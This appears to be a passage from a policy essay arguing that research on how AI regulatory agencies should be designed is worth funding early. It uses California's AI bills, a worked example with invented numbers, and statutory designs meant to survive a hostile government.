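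California provides the best evidence that research can wait. After the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, in time for a second bill, SB 53. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, and legislators wrote SB 53 to put its recommendations into effect. However, SB 53 requires little of a regulator, since the state sets no particular standard for developers' safety plans. A group with less than a year also has to rely heavily on existing findings, so its work is a poor substitute for the slow studies the critics have in mind.

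These cases suggest that staff and expertise are easier to add later than independence or a secure budget. But the cases are few and nearly all federal, and they don't show how often legislatures repair a bad design.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose that a study of how an AI agency should work takes three years. A law has a 30 percent chance of passing in year 1, a 40 percent chance of passing in year 4, and a 30 percent chance of never passing. The study is worth 1 if it is ready before the law passes, 0.5 if it is ready only in time for the rules that the agency writes over the following three years, and 0.2 if it is ready only in time for later amendments.

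| Law passes | Chance | Study starts in year 0, ready in year 3 | Study starts in year 2, ready in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30% | 0.5 (rules) | 0.2 (amendments) |
| Year 4 | 40% | 1 (statute) | 0.5 (rules) |
| Never | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The early study is worth 0.55 (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), and the late one is worth 0.26 (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5). A two-year delay therefore loses a little over half the value, even though neither study is ready for a law that passes in year 1.

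The result depends on how easily people can correct a law. If Green-Lowe is right that an agency can fix most things later, the rules might be worth 0.9 and amendments 0.8. The early study is then worth 0.67 and the late one 0.60, and a funder with something better to do in the meantime could reasonably wait. Waiting may also improve the study, because by year 2 there is more to observe. With the original numbers, though, the late study would have to be more than twice as good to make up for the delay.

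If timelines are short and everything that matters is decided by year 3, both studies arrive too late and are worth nothing. This possibility is the best argument against funding such a study, but it isn't a reason to delay one. A funder who gives it a 50 percent chance should halve both values, to about 0.28 and 0.13, which still leaves the early start worth about twice as much as the late one.

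The study's three-year length also matters. A six-month study starting in year 0 would be ready for the statute in either case and worth 0.7. Even if nothing after year 3 counted, it would still have a 30 percent chance of being in time for a law. Lawrence and colleagues needed only weeks to search agencies' records. So a funder with short timelines had reason to avoid long studies of regulators, but much less reason to avoid short ones.

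### When the agency stops working

Green-Lowe's plan depends on an agency that wants to update its thresholds. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a 2026 essay in Asterisk, questions that assumption. In engineering, a system that fails gracefully keeps working in some form after a part fails. Most AI policy in the United States has relied on the executive branch for expertise and enforcement, and the next president can undo it. The essay therefore argues that Congress should spread power and expertise more widely and put both in statute.

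One example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, but could go to federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could delay the case or rush out a bad decision, but it couldn't block the complaint indefinitely by not deciding it. Another idea is a network of technical experts, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general and courts. The author calls for statutory protection for this network, which it would need because, since the *Slaughter* ruling, the president can replace the commissioners who run the FTC.

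Legislators have tried similar devices. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model, and it included a fallback definition in case the agency issued no regulation before January 2027. Under the 2026 federal draft, state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Most major provisions of that draft would also expire after a set time, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An expiry date would make Congress revisit the design, when it could use research that came too late for the original law, but opponents could also end the provisions by letting them lapse.

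All this strengthens the case for starting early. In the invented example, suppose there is an even chance that a hostile government guts the agency before it can use research on its rules. That research is then worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. The early study falls only from 0.55 to about 0.48, because most of its value comes from the statute, while the late one falls from 0.26 to 0.16. The early start is now worth three times as much instead of twice. (This assumes that the statute itself survives, which is likelier if the study helped to make it robust.)

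It also changes which early research is worth funding. A 2023 study of how the US AI Safety Institute should organise its testing would have become much less useful when the government changed in January 2025. A study of how a state attorney general with no testing staff could prove that a developer had misreported its safety tests would still be useful, for example to California's attorney general. The *Asterisk* essay concedes that spreading authority around can slow down a good government as well as a bad one. Research on regulators could examine how much it would slow a good government down and which powers can safely stay in a single agency.
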